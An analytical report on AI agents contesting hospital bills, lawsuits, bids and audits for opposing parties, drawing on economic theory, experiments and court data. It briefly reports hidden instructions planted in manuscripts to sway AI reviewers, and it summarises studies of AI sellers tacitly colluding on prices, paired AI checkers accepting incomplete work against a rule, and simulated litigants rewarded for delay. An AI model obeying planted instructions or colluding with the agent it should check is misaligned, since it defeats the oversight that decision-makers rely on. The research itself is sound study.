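# When AI agents act for both sides: litigation, insurance claims, procurement bidding and audit

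## What are safeguards that rely on opposing parties, and what does automating both sides mean?

An adversarial check is a safeguard that works because parties with opposed interests examine and contest each other's claims. Many institutions depend on such checks to find errors. A defence lawyer looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, an insurer looks for padding in a hospital's bill, a rival bidder undercuts an inflated price, and an auditor tests accounts that a company wants its investors to believe. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and in some disputes they do it for both parties.

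In the United States, a dispute over a hospital bill can be automated on both sides. In one example, a patient has major bowel surgery, and the hospital then runs coding software on the record. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) describes such software, which scans doctors' notes and laboratory results for further diagnoses that raise the payment. In this case it adds anemia. According to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay by category, the "diagnosis-related group", and a secondary diagnosis can lift the stay into a better-paid tier. The insurer's software finds no blood transfusion to go with the anemia and cuts the payment back to the lower tier. The hospital then uses an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that takes a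 series of actions for someone with little step-by-step instruction. The agent drafts and sends an appeal and follows the account until the insurer's system decides, without a person arguing for either side.

The case is a composite. In HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), a trade article for hospital finance managers, a consultant outlines an appeals process in which a clinical reviewer still edits and approves the agent's letter. The automatic cuts on record mostly concern doctors' visits. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account of its workshop with hospitals, insurers, developers and federal agencies, reports that some insurers use algorithms to lower billing codes for these visits when the codes look inconsistent with the notes.

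### The parts of an adversarial check

The dispute over the anemia code works as a check because it has four features: opposed interests, separate information, effort spent on finding fault, and a consequence when someone finds it.

The hospital and the insurer have opposing interests here, since every extra dollar the hospital receives comes from the insurer. Opposing interests are harder to reproduce inside a single organisation. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people through structure, such as separate duties and adversarial review, and he built an AI writing system the same way. One agent drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The checking agent classed 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Waites ran no controlled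 comparison, and the system drafted the paper, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the structure contributed. The more important limit is that all the agents serve one owner, and none of them gains when a draft fails.

When opposing parties have different information, one can bring up what the other left out. A hospital has the patient's record, while the insurer has claims from many hospitals and can see when one hospital codes its patients as sicker than its peers do. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes a legal system in which a prosecutor agent and a defence agent argue over a criminal case, but both read the same case narrative. The prosecutor agent looks for facts that support liability, and the defence agent looks for exceptions and missing elements. This may well improve the legal analysis, but if the narrative omits a witness, neither agent can produce that witness.

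Contesting a claim costs money, and that cost determines which claims anyone contests. According to HFMA, the consultancy Premier put the cost of appealing a denied claim at $57.23 in 2023, so a hospital has reason to let small denials go. This cost is the part of the safeguard that AI changes most directly. The same HFMA article quotes a consultant whose firm develops such agents as saying that a nurse practitioner can review perhaps 50 denials in a very good week, and an agent around 3,500. The figure comes from a seller and may be too high, but even a tenth of it would change which denials are worth appealing.

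The consequence gives each side a reason to be careful before the other side checks its work. An insurer can refuse payment, and a court can punish a false filing. In late 2025, a federal judge in Alabama fined a legal team $5,000 over a motion citing case law that an AI system had invented, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Such penalties require someone to bear them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which compares AI agents across several professions, points out that a court filing needs a signature from someone who answers for it, a check that automated trading lacks.

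### Who opposes whom in four institutions

Litigation, insurance claims, procurement and audit combine these parts differently. The decider, who rules on the contest, is a neutral outsider in some and an interested party in others.

| Institution | Who opposes whom | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Plaintiff or prosecutor against defendant, usually through advocates | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Each side pays its lawyers, though in many countries the loser repays part of the winner's costs; the public largely funds the court |
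| Claims adjudication | Patient, doctor or hospital against insurer | The insurer at first, then a reviewer on appeal | Each side pays for its own staff and software, and premiums carry much of the cost |
| Procurement | Bidders against one another | The public buyer | Each bidder pays for its own bid; taxpayers pay the contract price |
| Audit | Auditor against the company's management | The auditor, who signs an opinion on the accounts | Usually the company under examination |

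A common-law judge does little investigating and relies on what the two advocates present. If both miss a precedent or a document, the judge will often miss it too. The judge is independent of the parties, but an insurer is the claimant's opponent and also makes the first decision on the claim, so the claimant's protection lies in the appeal. A health insurer may decide before treatment, when it requires approval in advance ("prior authorization"), or afterwards, when the bill arrives. In US health insurance, a patient can often take a final denial to an outside reviewer, while a hospital's dispute over price usually follows the steps in its contract with the insurer.

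Bidders in procurement seldom see each other's offers before the award. They check one another through price, because a firm that asks too much expects to lose to one that asks less. In many systems, a losing bidder can also challenge the award. The buyer benefits from this competition without having to argue for a lower price. But the safeguard is fragile because all the bidders may profit if they stop competing, and the buyer, the only party with reason to complain, sees only high prices.

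The two sides are less opposed in audit than in the other three settings. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can switch firms next time, so the auditor has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Law and professional rules counter this incentive with duties to investors, inspections and liability for careless work. Even a stubborn auditor has never been able to check everything. Alkan, a business journalist writing for the accountancy body ACCA, describes the traditional audit as a compromise in which the auditor takes samples and judges the rest from them. Audit firms now hope to analyse all of a client's entries by machine.

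### From drafting aid to two-sided automation

AI can assist both sides of a dispute without automating the dispute itself. According to the R Street Institute, a district attorney in Montgomery County, Texas, uses AI to summarise handwritten documents and translate Spanish, and the Los Angeles County Public Defender's office uses it to extract information from police reports. In both offices, lawyers still choose and make the arguments.

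When only one side uses AI, a person faces a machine. *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) describes a surgeon, Yolanda Troublefield, who asked an insurer to approve ear tubes and an adenoidectomy for an eight-year-old with recurrent ear infections. The insurer refused. Troublefield believes a language model read only the part of her note that called that day's infection "acute" and missed the recurrent diagnosis elsewhere, but the account doesn't confirm how the insurer reached its decision. If she is right, she had to respond to the model's error without AI of her own, possibly in a phone call with the insurer's doctor.

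Two-sided automation begins when AI agents do the main work of contesting for both opposing parties. Healthcare has come nearest to it. Several participants in the PHTI workshop said they had seen "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages about a single prior authorization. The workshop kept speakers anonymous, and their accounts do not show how common these exchanges are. Surveys suggest that many disputes still have people on at least one side. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large US health insurers, 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. On the hospitals' side, HFMA cites a 2025 survey in which 14 percent of respondents said their organisation had deployed AI in billing and collection.

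Audit is further behind by this definition, despite the investment in it. In April 2026, EY handed part of its journal-entry analysis to agents on a platform its staff use for about 160,000 audits a year. Alkan reports that the firm expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. Professionals still decide whether an agent's finding is accurate and relevant. Clients are adopting AI too, but a company that uses AI to run its business does not necessarily use an agent to answer its auditor.

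Agents on both sides also read what the opponent has written. This is unavoidable in court, where each party's filing becomes part of the other's input, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives it as one reason legal agents are harder to secure than trading agents. Outside court, 18 research manuscripts in July 2025 already contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. An agent might act on such an instruction even if a human opponent might overlook it.

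### How an agent adapts to its opponent

Developers can train an AI agent by letting it attempt a task many times, scoring the results, and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score need not reward truth. *LegalSim* (2025) is a simulation in which AI litigants learn over repeated play. Besides winning, their objectives include imposing costs on the opponent, causing delay and gaining leverage for a settlement, at the risk of court sanctions. Although the court and both parties are simulated, the set-up shows that an agent scored this way could learn to make a lawsuit expensive without learning to make a better case.

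Memory changes an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts language models in charge of four competing firms. In each period, an agent receives a table of the last 20 periods, with every firm's price and its own sales and profit. It also receives two notes it wrote the period before, a plan and an "insight", each of at most 40 words. It has no other memory and cannot talk to its rivals, but it can see from the table what the other firms did after it raised or cut a price, and it can use the notes to carry a lesson into the next period. An agent that deals with the same insurer or opposing law firm every week could keep much fuller notes.

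A vendor can also change one side's tactics. Collins reports that Bradford Bichey, a surgeon in Indiana, developed a product that tailors prior authorization requests to each insurer, using the requirements the insurer publishes online. When an insurer changes its criteria, the vendor of such a product can update it for every customer at once, and a doctor using it may never notice that her side has changed tactics. Behaviour can shift without anyone intending it, and EY monitors its audit agents for "model drift", a gradual departure from their original performance.

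In co-adaptation, each side changes its behaviour in response to the other's, through training, memory or commercial updating. Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, expects this in prior authorization. He told Collins that his software will learn how to document a case for approval, and the insurer's will then get smarter and deny it. Scott was predicting a future he fears, and co-adaptation can also take other directions.

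### Escalation, accommodation and correlated error

Scott predicts escalation, in which both sides contest more and so raise volume and cost without improving decisions. One healthcare provider at the PHTI workshop complained of a growing review queue because "bots don't get tired of asking questions". But a longer queue doesn't by itself establish escalation, since people may have contested too few decisions before. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, patients and doctors appeal only 12 percent of prior authorization denials, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. People presumably appeal their stronger cases first, but some of the uncontested denials were probably wrong too, and easier appeals that corrected them would be an improvement.

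In accommodation, by contrast, the sides contest less than the institution needs, whether or not they have agreed to do so. Among competing sellers, this can be tacit collusion, where rivals sustain a jointly profitable outcome without any agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that AI sellers running on models of different sizes settled into this pattern, with the larger model holding a high price and the smaller one following.

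Accommodation can also happen between checkers. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of AI agents repeatedly judge each other's work on computer code. The rule allowed an agent to accept work only if it had received its partner's complete log, but the log was always too large for the message channel, so an agent following the rule had to reject. The reward usually favoured accepting. Once a pair had settled into accepting work without the complete log, Cahyono announced that the reward had stopped. Depending on the model, both agents still accepted in 56, 97 or 100 percent of the later rounds, and erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair. The two agents were never true opponents, because both had gained from accepting, but the experiment shows that lenience can outlast the incentive that produced it.

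Correlated error, in which two systems tend to be wrong on the same cases, can occur without any adaptation. One system then seldom catches the other's mistake. If Troublefield's practice had used software to prepare the request for ear tubes, and that software had also taken "acute" for the whole diagnosis, the request would have described the wrong illness. The insurer's refusal would have looked correct, and neither system would have flagged the mistake. This is easier to imagine when both sides use the same supplier. Stanford HAI found that most vendors in this market target either insurers or providers, while some newer ones sell to both, but that finding does not show how often the two sides' tools fail together.

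Escalation is at least visible, because it produces more disputes. Accommodation and correlated error both produce few disputes, as more accurate claims would, so an institution could mistake either for an improvement. These two problems also need different fixes, because an accommodating checker is able to find the fault but lets it pass, while a checker with the same blind spot as its opponent can't find the fault however carefully it checks.

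### Compared with what?

The time before AI is a poor baseline for judging two-sided automation, because many parties face opponents who already use AI. Bichey built his product after insurers, which used to send about five demands for documentation at a time, began sending batches of 50, in language that suggested to him an early experiment with AI. Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain, called its AI tools a response to growing denials and underpayment. Insurers, in turn, say that hospitals' AI-assisted coding forced them to respond. Whichever side automated first, the other can automate too or keep contesting by hand.

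Two-sided automation should therefore often be compared with automation on one side only. It could cost more than the old manual process and still leave the weaker party better off than if only its opponent had automated. Before-and-after figures can't show whether it did. For example, Wilkins reports the insurers' association's estimate that more complex hospital coding added $942 million to its plans' costs. That estimate measures what hospitals billed, not what they would have been paid if only the insurers had used AI. PHTI warns that insurers' across-the-board cuts may fall on providers who never had the extra revenue from AI coding, and federal data suggest that these providers are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

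## Why should a contest between interested parties reveal the truth, and when does it fail?

Whether it helps to automate the second side depends on what a contest between interested parties does for the decider. Economists have two main explanations. The contest may get the parties to show evidence they already have, or it may give someone a reason to look for evidence that nobody has yet. Both explanations depend on conditions that courts, insurers and public buyers meet only in part. Other models explain how the check fails, either because the party under examination pays the checker to keep quiet or because the two sides spend heavily on efforts that cancel each other out.

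### When the parties already have the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, first consider a decider who hears from only one interested party. The party knows the facts and can prove them, and it can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a medical record proves how severe a case was on a scale from 1 to 5, a hospital earns more for a higher number, and the hospital can choose whether to show the record. A hospital with a 5 would show it, so a sophisticated decider infers that a hospital that withholds its record has a 4 at most. That gives hospitals with a 4 a reason to show theirs, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until only a hospital with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing its record. The decider learns the truth without hearing from an opposing party, by assuming the worst of anyone who withholds proof.

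This works only if the decider knows what the party wants and what it could have proved. An unsophisticated decider takes the evidence at face value and infers nothing from silence. Milgrom and Roberts show that a rival can make up for this if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For any wrong decision the decider might reach, at least one party must prefer the decision that the full facts would support, and must be able to prove those facts. Suppose the decider is about to pay for a severity of 4 when the record supports a 2. The insurer would rather pay for a 2, so if it has the record, it produces the page that shows a 2. If the decider is about to pay for a 1, the hospital produces the same page. In both cases the decider can correct the mistake just by reading the evidence, without inferring anything from silence.

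Real disputes fall short of these assumptions. An insurer often lacks the patient's full record, so it can't produce a page that the other side leaves out. Court rules that make litigants hand documents to each other ("discovery") bring a lawsuit closer to the model by giving both sides much of the same evidence. Bidders' interests may not be opposed. If they all gain from a high price, none of them wants to prove to the buyer that the job can be done cheaply. The decider must also be able to take in everything the parties send, which becomes less plausible as submissions get longer.

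Parties may also falsify evidence. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet model two parties who can misrepresent the facts at a cost, and find that each distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. Their arbiter also considers the cost of the procedure, so he hears both parties when testifying is cheap, one when it costs more, and neither when it is very expensive. Cheap AI drafting would push such an arbiter towards hearing both. But the model also assumes that false statements are costly to make, and AI can make those cheaper too.

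A party can mislead a decider using only true evidence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender with no opponent chose which verifiable evidence from a larger pool to show a receiver. They conclude that selection often distorts communication more than concealment does. Some receivers also didn't adjust enough for the sender having chosen what they saw.

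When two parties oppose each other, one's selective use of evidence can offset the other's. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare two kinds of court. In their adversarial court, the ruling depends on the difference between each side's most favourable piece of evidence. In their inquisitorial court, a neutral judge gathers the evidence and takes the average. (Judges in much of continental Europe play this more active role.) The parties have better information, but the judge has no stake in the outcome, and Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither arrangement always does better.

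The offset depends on how much each side can search. Suppose that a fire caused $100,000 of damage, that honest valuations are independent and follow a bell curve centered on that figure with a standard deviation of $10,000, and that the court takes the midpoint between the owner's highest valuation and the insurer's lowest. If each side obtains ten valuations and shows its best, the two figures will average about $115,000 and $85,000, and the midpoint will average the correct $100,000. If the owner uses AI to obtain 1,000 valuations while the insurer still obtains ten, the owner's best figure averages about $132,000 and the midpoint rises to roughly $108,500, even though every valuation in evidence is genuine. If the insurer also obtains 1,000, the midpoint returns to $100,000, but the two figures are much further apart, and a court that heard only one of them would be badly wrong.

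### When someone has to look for the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties know the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get someone to find the facts, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out their model compactly. A decider must choose between policy A, policy B and the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. If evidence turns up for only one of them, the decider should adopt that policy. If it turns up for both or for neither, the status quo is best. Each search takes an investigator effort K and succeeds with probability x. The investigator's pay has to depend on the final decision, because nobody could prove the effort or the evidence in a dispute over pay.

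Suppose each advocate's effort costs K = $1,000 and finds evidence with probability x = 0.4. The advocate for A earns a fee only if the decider chooses A, which requires her to find her evidence and the advocate for B not to find his. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, so a fee of K/[x(1 − x)], about $4,170, covers her effort on average. The advocate for B gets the same terms, so the decider pays an expected $2,000 for a complete search, exactly what the two advocates' effort costs.

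Now suppose one neutral investigator is responsible for both searches and earns a fee whenever the decision departs from the status quo. If she looks on both sides, she earns the fee with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent. If she looks on only one side, she still earns it 40 percent of the time. The second search costs her $1,000 but raises her chance of payment by only eight percentage points, because it often turns up evidence that cancels what she has already found. She will do it only if the fee is at least $12,500, so the decider's expected bill is $6,000 rather than $2,000. Once x reaches one half, the second search doesn't raise her chance of payment at all, and no fee will persuade her to do it. Paying her for the status quo doesn't help, since she can get that outcome by doing nothing.

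The argument concerns motives, so it applies to an AI agent only as far as the agent's training rewards particular outcomes. An agent that reliably searched on both sides when told to would not need an opponent to motivate it. But an agent whose developer scored it only on the final decision could learn to stop searching early, as the neutral investigator does. Cheaper search reduces K and therefore the extra cost of using one investigator. More successful search raises x, which makes a single investigator harder to motivate. The net effect of better AI on the case for advocates is therefore unclear.

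Beniers and colleagues add time to the model. If both advocates search at once and A's advocate finds evidence early, the best result B's advocate can still get is the status quo. She will stop searching unless that result also earns her something. A reward for the status quo keeps her searching, but she sometimes collects it without having done any work. The decider can avoid part of this expense by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. European budgeting often follows this order, with spending ministries arguing for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Searching in turn means a slower decision or a shorter search, though fast AI agents would presumably reduce the delay.

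A decision-maker could also investigate for himself. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds that an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing the two parties instead, even if he is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. If one party is more likely to have evidence, the arbitrator can treat its silence as evidence against it, whereas he learns less when his own search finds nothing.

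### When the checker gains from silence

All these benefits disappear if the checker would rather not report what it finds. In Tirole's 1986 model, an owner employs a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the worker could produce more. He can't invent such proof, but he can hide it, and the worker may pay him to do so.

Suppose the worker gains G if the supervisor keeps quiet, and the owner pays the supervisor R for reporting. The worker will offer at most G, so a side deal is unprofitable when R is at least G. If someone discovers the deal with probability p and the supervisor then loses L, the owner can pay less, as long as R + pL ≥ G.

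*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) applies this reasoning to shareholders who rely on an auditor's report to control a manager. A heavier penalty for the manager also increases the bribe he is willing to pay the auditor. If a bad report would cost him $1 million, shareholders who can't detect a bribe must offer the auditor at least $1 million for that report, and if they double the penalty, they must double the reward. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishment has no upper limit and audits are free. In their model, an auditor is useful only if the auditor has good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

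Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing in the model but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but never collude. Real external auditors probably fall between the two, because the fees they expect from keeping a client are legal but can work like a bribe. For them, R + pL consists mostly of the reputation that a careful audit protects and the legal damages it avoids.

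Tolerating some collusion may even be cheaper than preventing it. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, suppose that some auditors are honest, others are not, and the owner can't tell them apart. If the owner offers a reward large enough to stop dishonest auditors from taking bribes, it also goes to honest auditors, who would have refused bribes anyway. Without the reward, dishonest auditors take bribes, which weakens deterrence. Whether the reward is worth paying depends on how common dishonest auditors are.

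A checker can also agree in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the extended model, the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. This is mildly encouraging for AI checking, where a thorough review may cost very little. But the parties can accommodate each other without any payment. In Cahyono's experiment with paired AI agents, the reward scheme favoured accepting incomplete work, so in effect G exceeded R for both agents from the start. And bidders who meet repeatedly can keep prices high just by punishing anyone who undercuts.

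### When effort only offsets effort

In theories of disclosure and search, effort produces evidence, but in a contest model it mainly improves one side's chances at the expense of the other's. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* models a lawsuit as a contest in which both litigants choose their effort at the same time, each trying to maximise its own return.

In the simplest version, two sides compete for a prize worth V. Side 1 files x pages at a cost of c1 per page, and side 2 files y pages at c2 per page. Side 1 wins with probability x/(x + y), which is its share of all the pages. Its expected return is therefore

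V·x/(x + y) − c1·x

Side 1 adds pages until one more would bring in exactly what it costs, and side 2 does the same. Setting the derivative of each side's return to zero gives

V·y/(x + y)² = c1 and V·x/(x + y)² = c2

Dividing one equation by the other gives c1·x = c2·y, so both sides spend the same amount however much their costs per page differ. Side 1's chance of winning is then c2/(c1 + c2). Adding the equations gives the total number of pages, x + y = V/(c1 + c2).

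If both sides have the same cost c per page, each files V/(4c) pages, spends V/4 and wins half the time. Halving c doubles the number of pages but doesn't change the spending or the odds. If side 1's pages cost a quarter as much as side 2's, side 1 wins 80 percent of the time, whatever the merits of its case.

The table below works this out for a $100,000 dispute in which a page costs $50 to produce by hand and $12.50 with AI.

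| | Pages, side 1 | Pages, side 2 | Spending by each side | Side 1's chance of winning | Side 2's expected return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side automated | 500 | 500 | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Only side 1 automated | 1,280 | 320 | $16,000 | 80% | $4,000 |
| Both sides automated | 2,000 | 2,000 | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 |

Once side 1 has automated, side 2 has a strong incentive to do the same, because automating raises its expected return from $4,000 back to $25,000. But the decider then receives 4,000 pages instead of the original 1,000. Automating the second side can therefore restore the balance between the parties while overwhelming the decider. The parties also spend least when the contest is most lopsided, so a fall in legal spending doesn't reliably show that a dispute has become fairer.

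When its opponent's costs fall, Side 2 cuts its filing from 500 pages to 320. *Information Gatekeepers* reports a similar response in a laboratory game where two adversaries could pay to gather evidence. People gathered more when their own cost was low and when their adversary's cost was high. Their behaviour was close to the theory's predictions. They made mistakes in about 15 percent of cases, more often by gathering too much evidence than too little, and learned little over 40 rounds. The game differs from a contest over pages, but it supports the idea that lowering one side's cost of gathering evidence discourages the other side from gathering it.

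The contest model leaves out merit, which can be added by counting each page from side 1 m times as much as a page from side 2. The sides still spend equal amounts, and side 1's chance of winning becomes m·c2/(m·c2 + c1). If side 1's case is a quarter as strong as its opponent's and their costs are equal, side 1 wins 20 percent of the time. If automation then cuts side 1's costs to a quarter of its opponent's, it wins 50 percent of the time. Its chance returns to 20 percent when the opponent automates too, so in this version equal access to automation restores the stronger case's advantage.

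That result requires a decider who can still tell a strong page from a weak one. If an overloaded judge cannot, m moves towards 1 and merit matters less. The model leaves this out, since its decider reads 4,000 pages as carefully as 1,000. It also holds the number of disputes fixed, although cheaper filing would make more of them worth starting. Finally, it assumes that both sides calculate correctly, but people in laboratory contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, so V/4 may underestimate what human litigants spend.

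An institution can reduce what the parties gain from spending. Parisi treats the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as a matter of degree, depending on how much weight the judge's own findings have. The more weight they have, the less either party can achieve by filing more. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But private wealth limits what the parties can spend on investigation, which can lead to large inequalities. Inquisitorial procedure may then be better, because the state controls all the spending. Cheap AI would ease the limit for a poor defendant if his tools were about as good as the prosecutor's.

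### Experiments with people

Psychologists began testing parts of this theory in the 1970s. In 1972, John Thibaut and colleagues had some deciders hear the facts of a case from two opposed presenters and others hear them from one. Prior bias influenced the final judgement less when there were two presenters. Hearing from opposing sides can apparently help a decider who starts with the wrong idea, even if the facts are the same.

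*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, an early experiment in the same line of research, studied how people search for facts as well as how they present them. The experimenters controlled how strongly the facts participants found favoured one party. Advocates whose early findings went against their client searched harder than investigators who worked for the court. This extra searching fits Dewatripont and Tirole's view of what motivates an advocate, but it also gave the decider a more even picture than the facts warranted.

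Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared the procedures more directly in 2000. Each dispute had a party who should win, "Mr. Right", and one who should lose, "Mr. Wrong". Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit him. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties gathered and presented the facts, and the decider stayed passive until the ruling. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the decider ran the inquiry, and the parties served only as witnesses. When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate rulings. When Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

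The clue matters because an opponent can't expose what he doesn't know to ask about, which is also why Milgrom and Roberts need informed parties. This suggests that AI agents may be more useful for reading than for writing. An insurer's agent that compares one hospital's claims with thousands of others may find the clue, while an agent that only drafts longer letters produces more text without exposing anything.

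Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from the same experiment to study disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory implies that adversarial procedure should be more accurate in these disputes if one party is better informed, because the decider can hold that party's silence against it. Instead, rulings were more accurate under the inquisitorial procedure. People may be worse at drawing conclusions from silence than the theory requires, much as some of Farina and colleagues' receivers made too little allowance for selection.

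Deciders under the adversarial procedure also tended to split the disputed sum equally, which is consistent with Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that advocacy favours moderate outcomes. An equal split benefits a party that deserved nothing, so if a judge who can't resolve a dispute tends to divide the money, a party with a weak case and a cheap AI agent has a reason to keep the dispute unresolved.

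## What happens to litigation when both sides can file at almost no cost?

Courts can leave people fairly free to file lawsuits, motions and demands for documents partly because each takes work. Having to draft a motion or search an archive discourages a good deal of pointless litigation without a judge having to forbid it. Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, predicted that software would unsettle rules that depend on this effort. They wrote before ChatGPT and worried most about tools that large companies and law firms could afford and their opponents could not. The clearest change in the court records has instead come from people without lawyers.

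### Three predictions from before ChatGPT

In American discovery, the side that asks for documents doesn't pay for the other side's search, so a plaintiff can impose large costs on a company and win a settlement for a weak claim. In a 2020 draft of their article, Engstrom and Gelbach cite a survey of federal cases in which the median defendant spent about $5,400 on discovery and the median plaintiff $3,000. Lawyers had already begun to use predictive coding, in which they label a sample of documents and train software to find the other relevant ones. Engstrom and Gelbach expected this to lower discovery costs and narrow the gap between the sides. That would weaken the case for limiting discovery requests and for the Supreme Court's rule, set in 2007 and 2009, that a complaint must be plausible before discovery begins.

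Software that reviews documents might not produce the expected savings. Judges may allow larger requests once each document costs less to review, and a party can choose its training sample so that the software misses the most damaging documents. It is hard to tell which of these has happened, because the parties exchange documents outside the public docket. The rule that a complaint must state a plausible claim remains in force, and courts now also use it to screen complaints that plaintiffs write with AI early in a case.

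Engstrom and Gelbach were more sceptical about software that predicts which court will favour a litigant. Suppose judges in court A dismiss 60 percent of injury cases and judges in court B only 20 percent. Defendants who know this will all try to move their cases to A. But if B's cases were stronger to begin with, they will still be strong after the move, and A's dismissal rate will fall. The data was also expensive. A litigant who needed three documents from each of 20,000 cases, at $1.50 per document, would pay $90,000 in court fees before analysing anything. Better AI makes the documents easier to read but solves neither problem. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) attribute an unusual rise in Vermont's federal filings to forum shopping by a group of self-represented immigration litigants. It is unclear whether they used AI to choose the court.

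Engstrom and Gelbach's third prediction was that litigants would start demanding the output of each other's software, including its estimate of what the case was worth. Judges would then have to decide whether to protect that output as "work product", the material a lawyer prepares for a case. Since *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, a party has generally been unable to obtain its opponent's work product. The rule stops one side from benefiting from the other's effort, but it also protects the advantage of whoever can afford the better lawyer.

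In 2026, judges began to rule on whether opponents can see the material a litigant produces with AI, though the disputes have mostly been about what non-lawyers typed into public chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could see documents a criminal defendant had made with an AI tool. He refused work-product protection because the defendant had acted without instructions from his lawyer, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan had ruled differently in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It held that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so a litigant who uses one has not disclosed anything to an outsider, according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

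Several later rulings followed the Michigan court. The law firm Jones Walker describes a Texas decision, *Tate*, that protected a businessman's ChatGPT conversations. The judge reasoned that a party loses protection only by disclosing its work to an adversary or by substantially raising the risk that an adversary will get it. Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* reports that in June 2026 a New York court quashed a subpoena that sought a self-represented defendant's prompts from OpenAI. Where this protection holds, AI agents on opposite sides can adapt to each other's filings but not to the drafts and estimates behind them.

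### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They also matched 46 million docket entries to cases in 54 of the 94 federal districts. A docket entry records an event in a case, such as a motion, response, order or hearing date. They looked only at the first 180 days of each case, so that they could compare old cases fairly with recent ones that may still be open.

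| | Before generative AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Such cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (second quarter of 2025) |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 (second quarter of 2025) |

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more early docket entries per court than before generative AI. Most of that increase came from there being more cases. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, which implies that cases per court rose by roughly 87 percent. The additional entries per case were concentrated in simpler disputes, such as civil rights and foreclosure. In complex fields such as patents, entries per self-represented case barely changed, going from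 19.0 to 19.2.

Shah and Levy describe a rise on "both sides", meaning in cases with a self-represented party and in cases with lawyers. They do not compare plaintiffs with defendants. An entry may also be a judge's order, so the count combines both parties' work with the court's. Almost all the growth in self-representation is among plaintiffs. Cases with self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 19,705 a year before 2023 to 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while cases with self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Cases with no lawyer on either side, where both parties might rely on chatbots, rose from 775 to only 1,081.

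To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 36 flagged complaints, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 13 to 24 percent. It is probably too low for self-represented plaintiffs, because the sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and underrepresents those filed by people without one.

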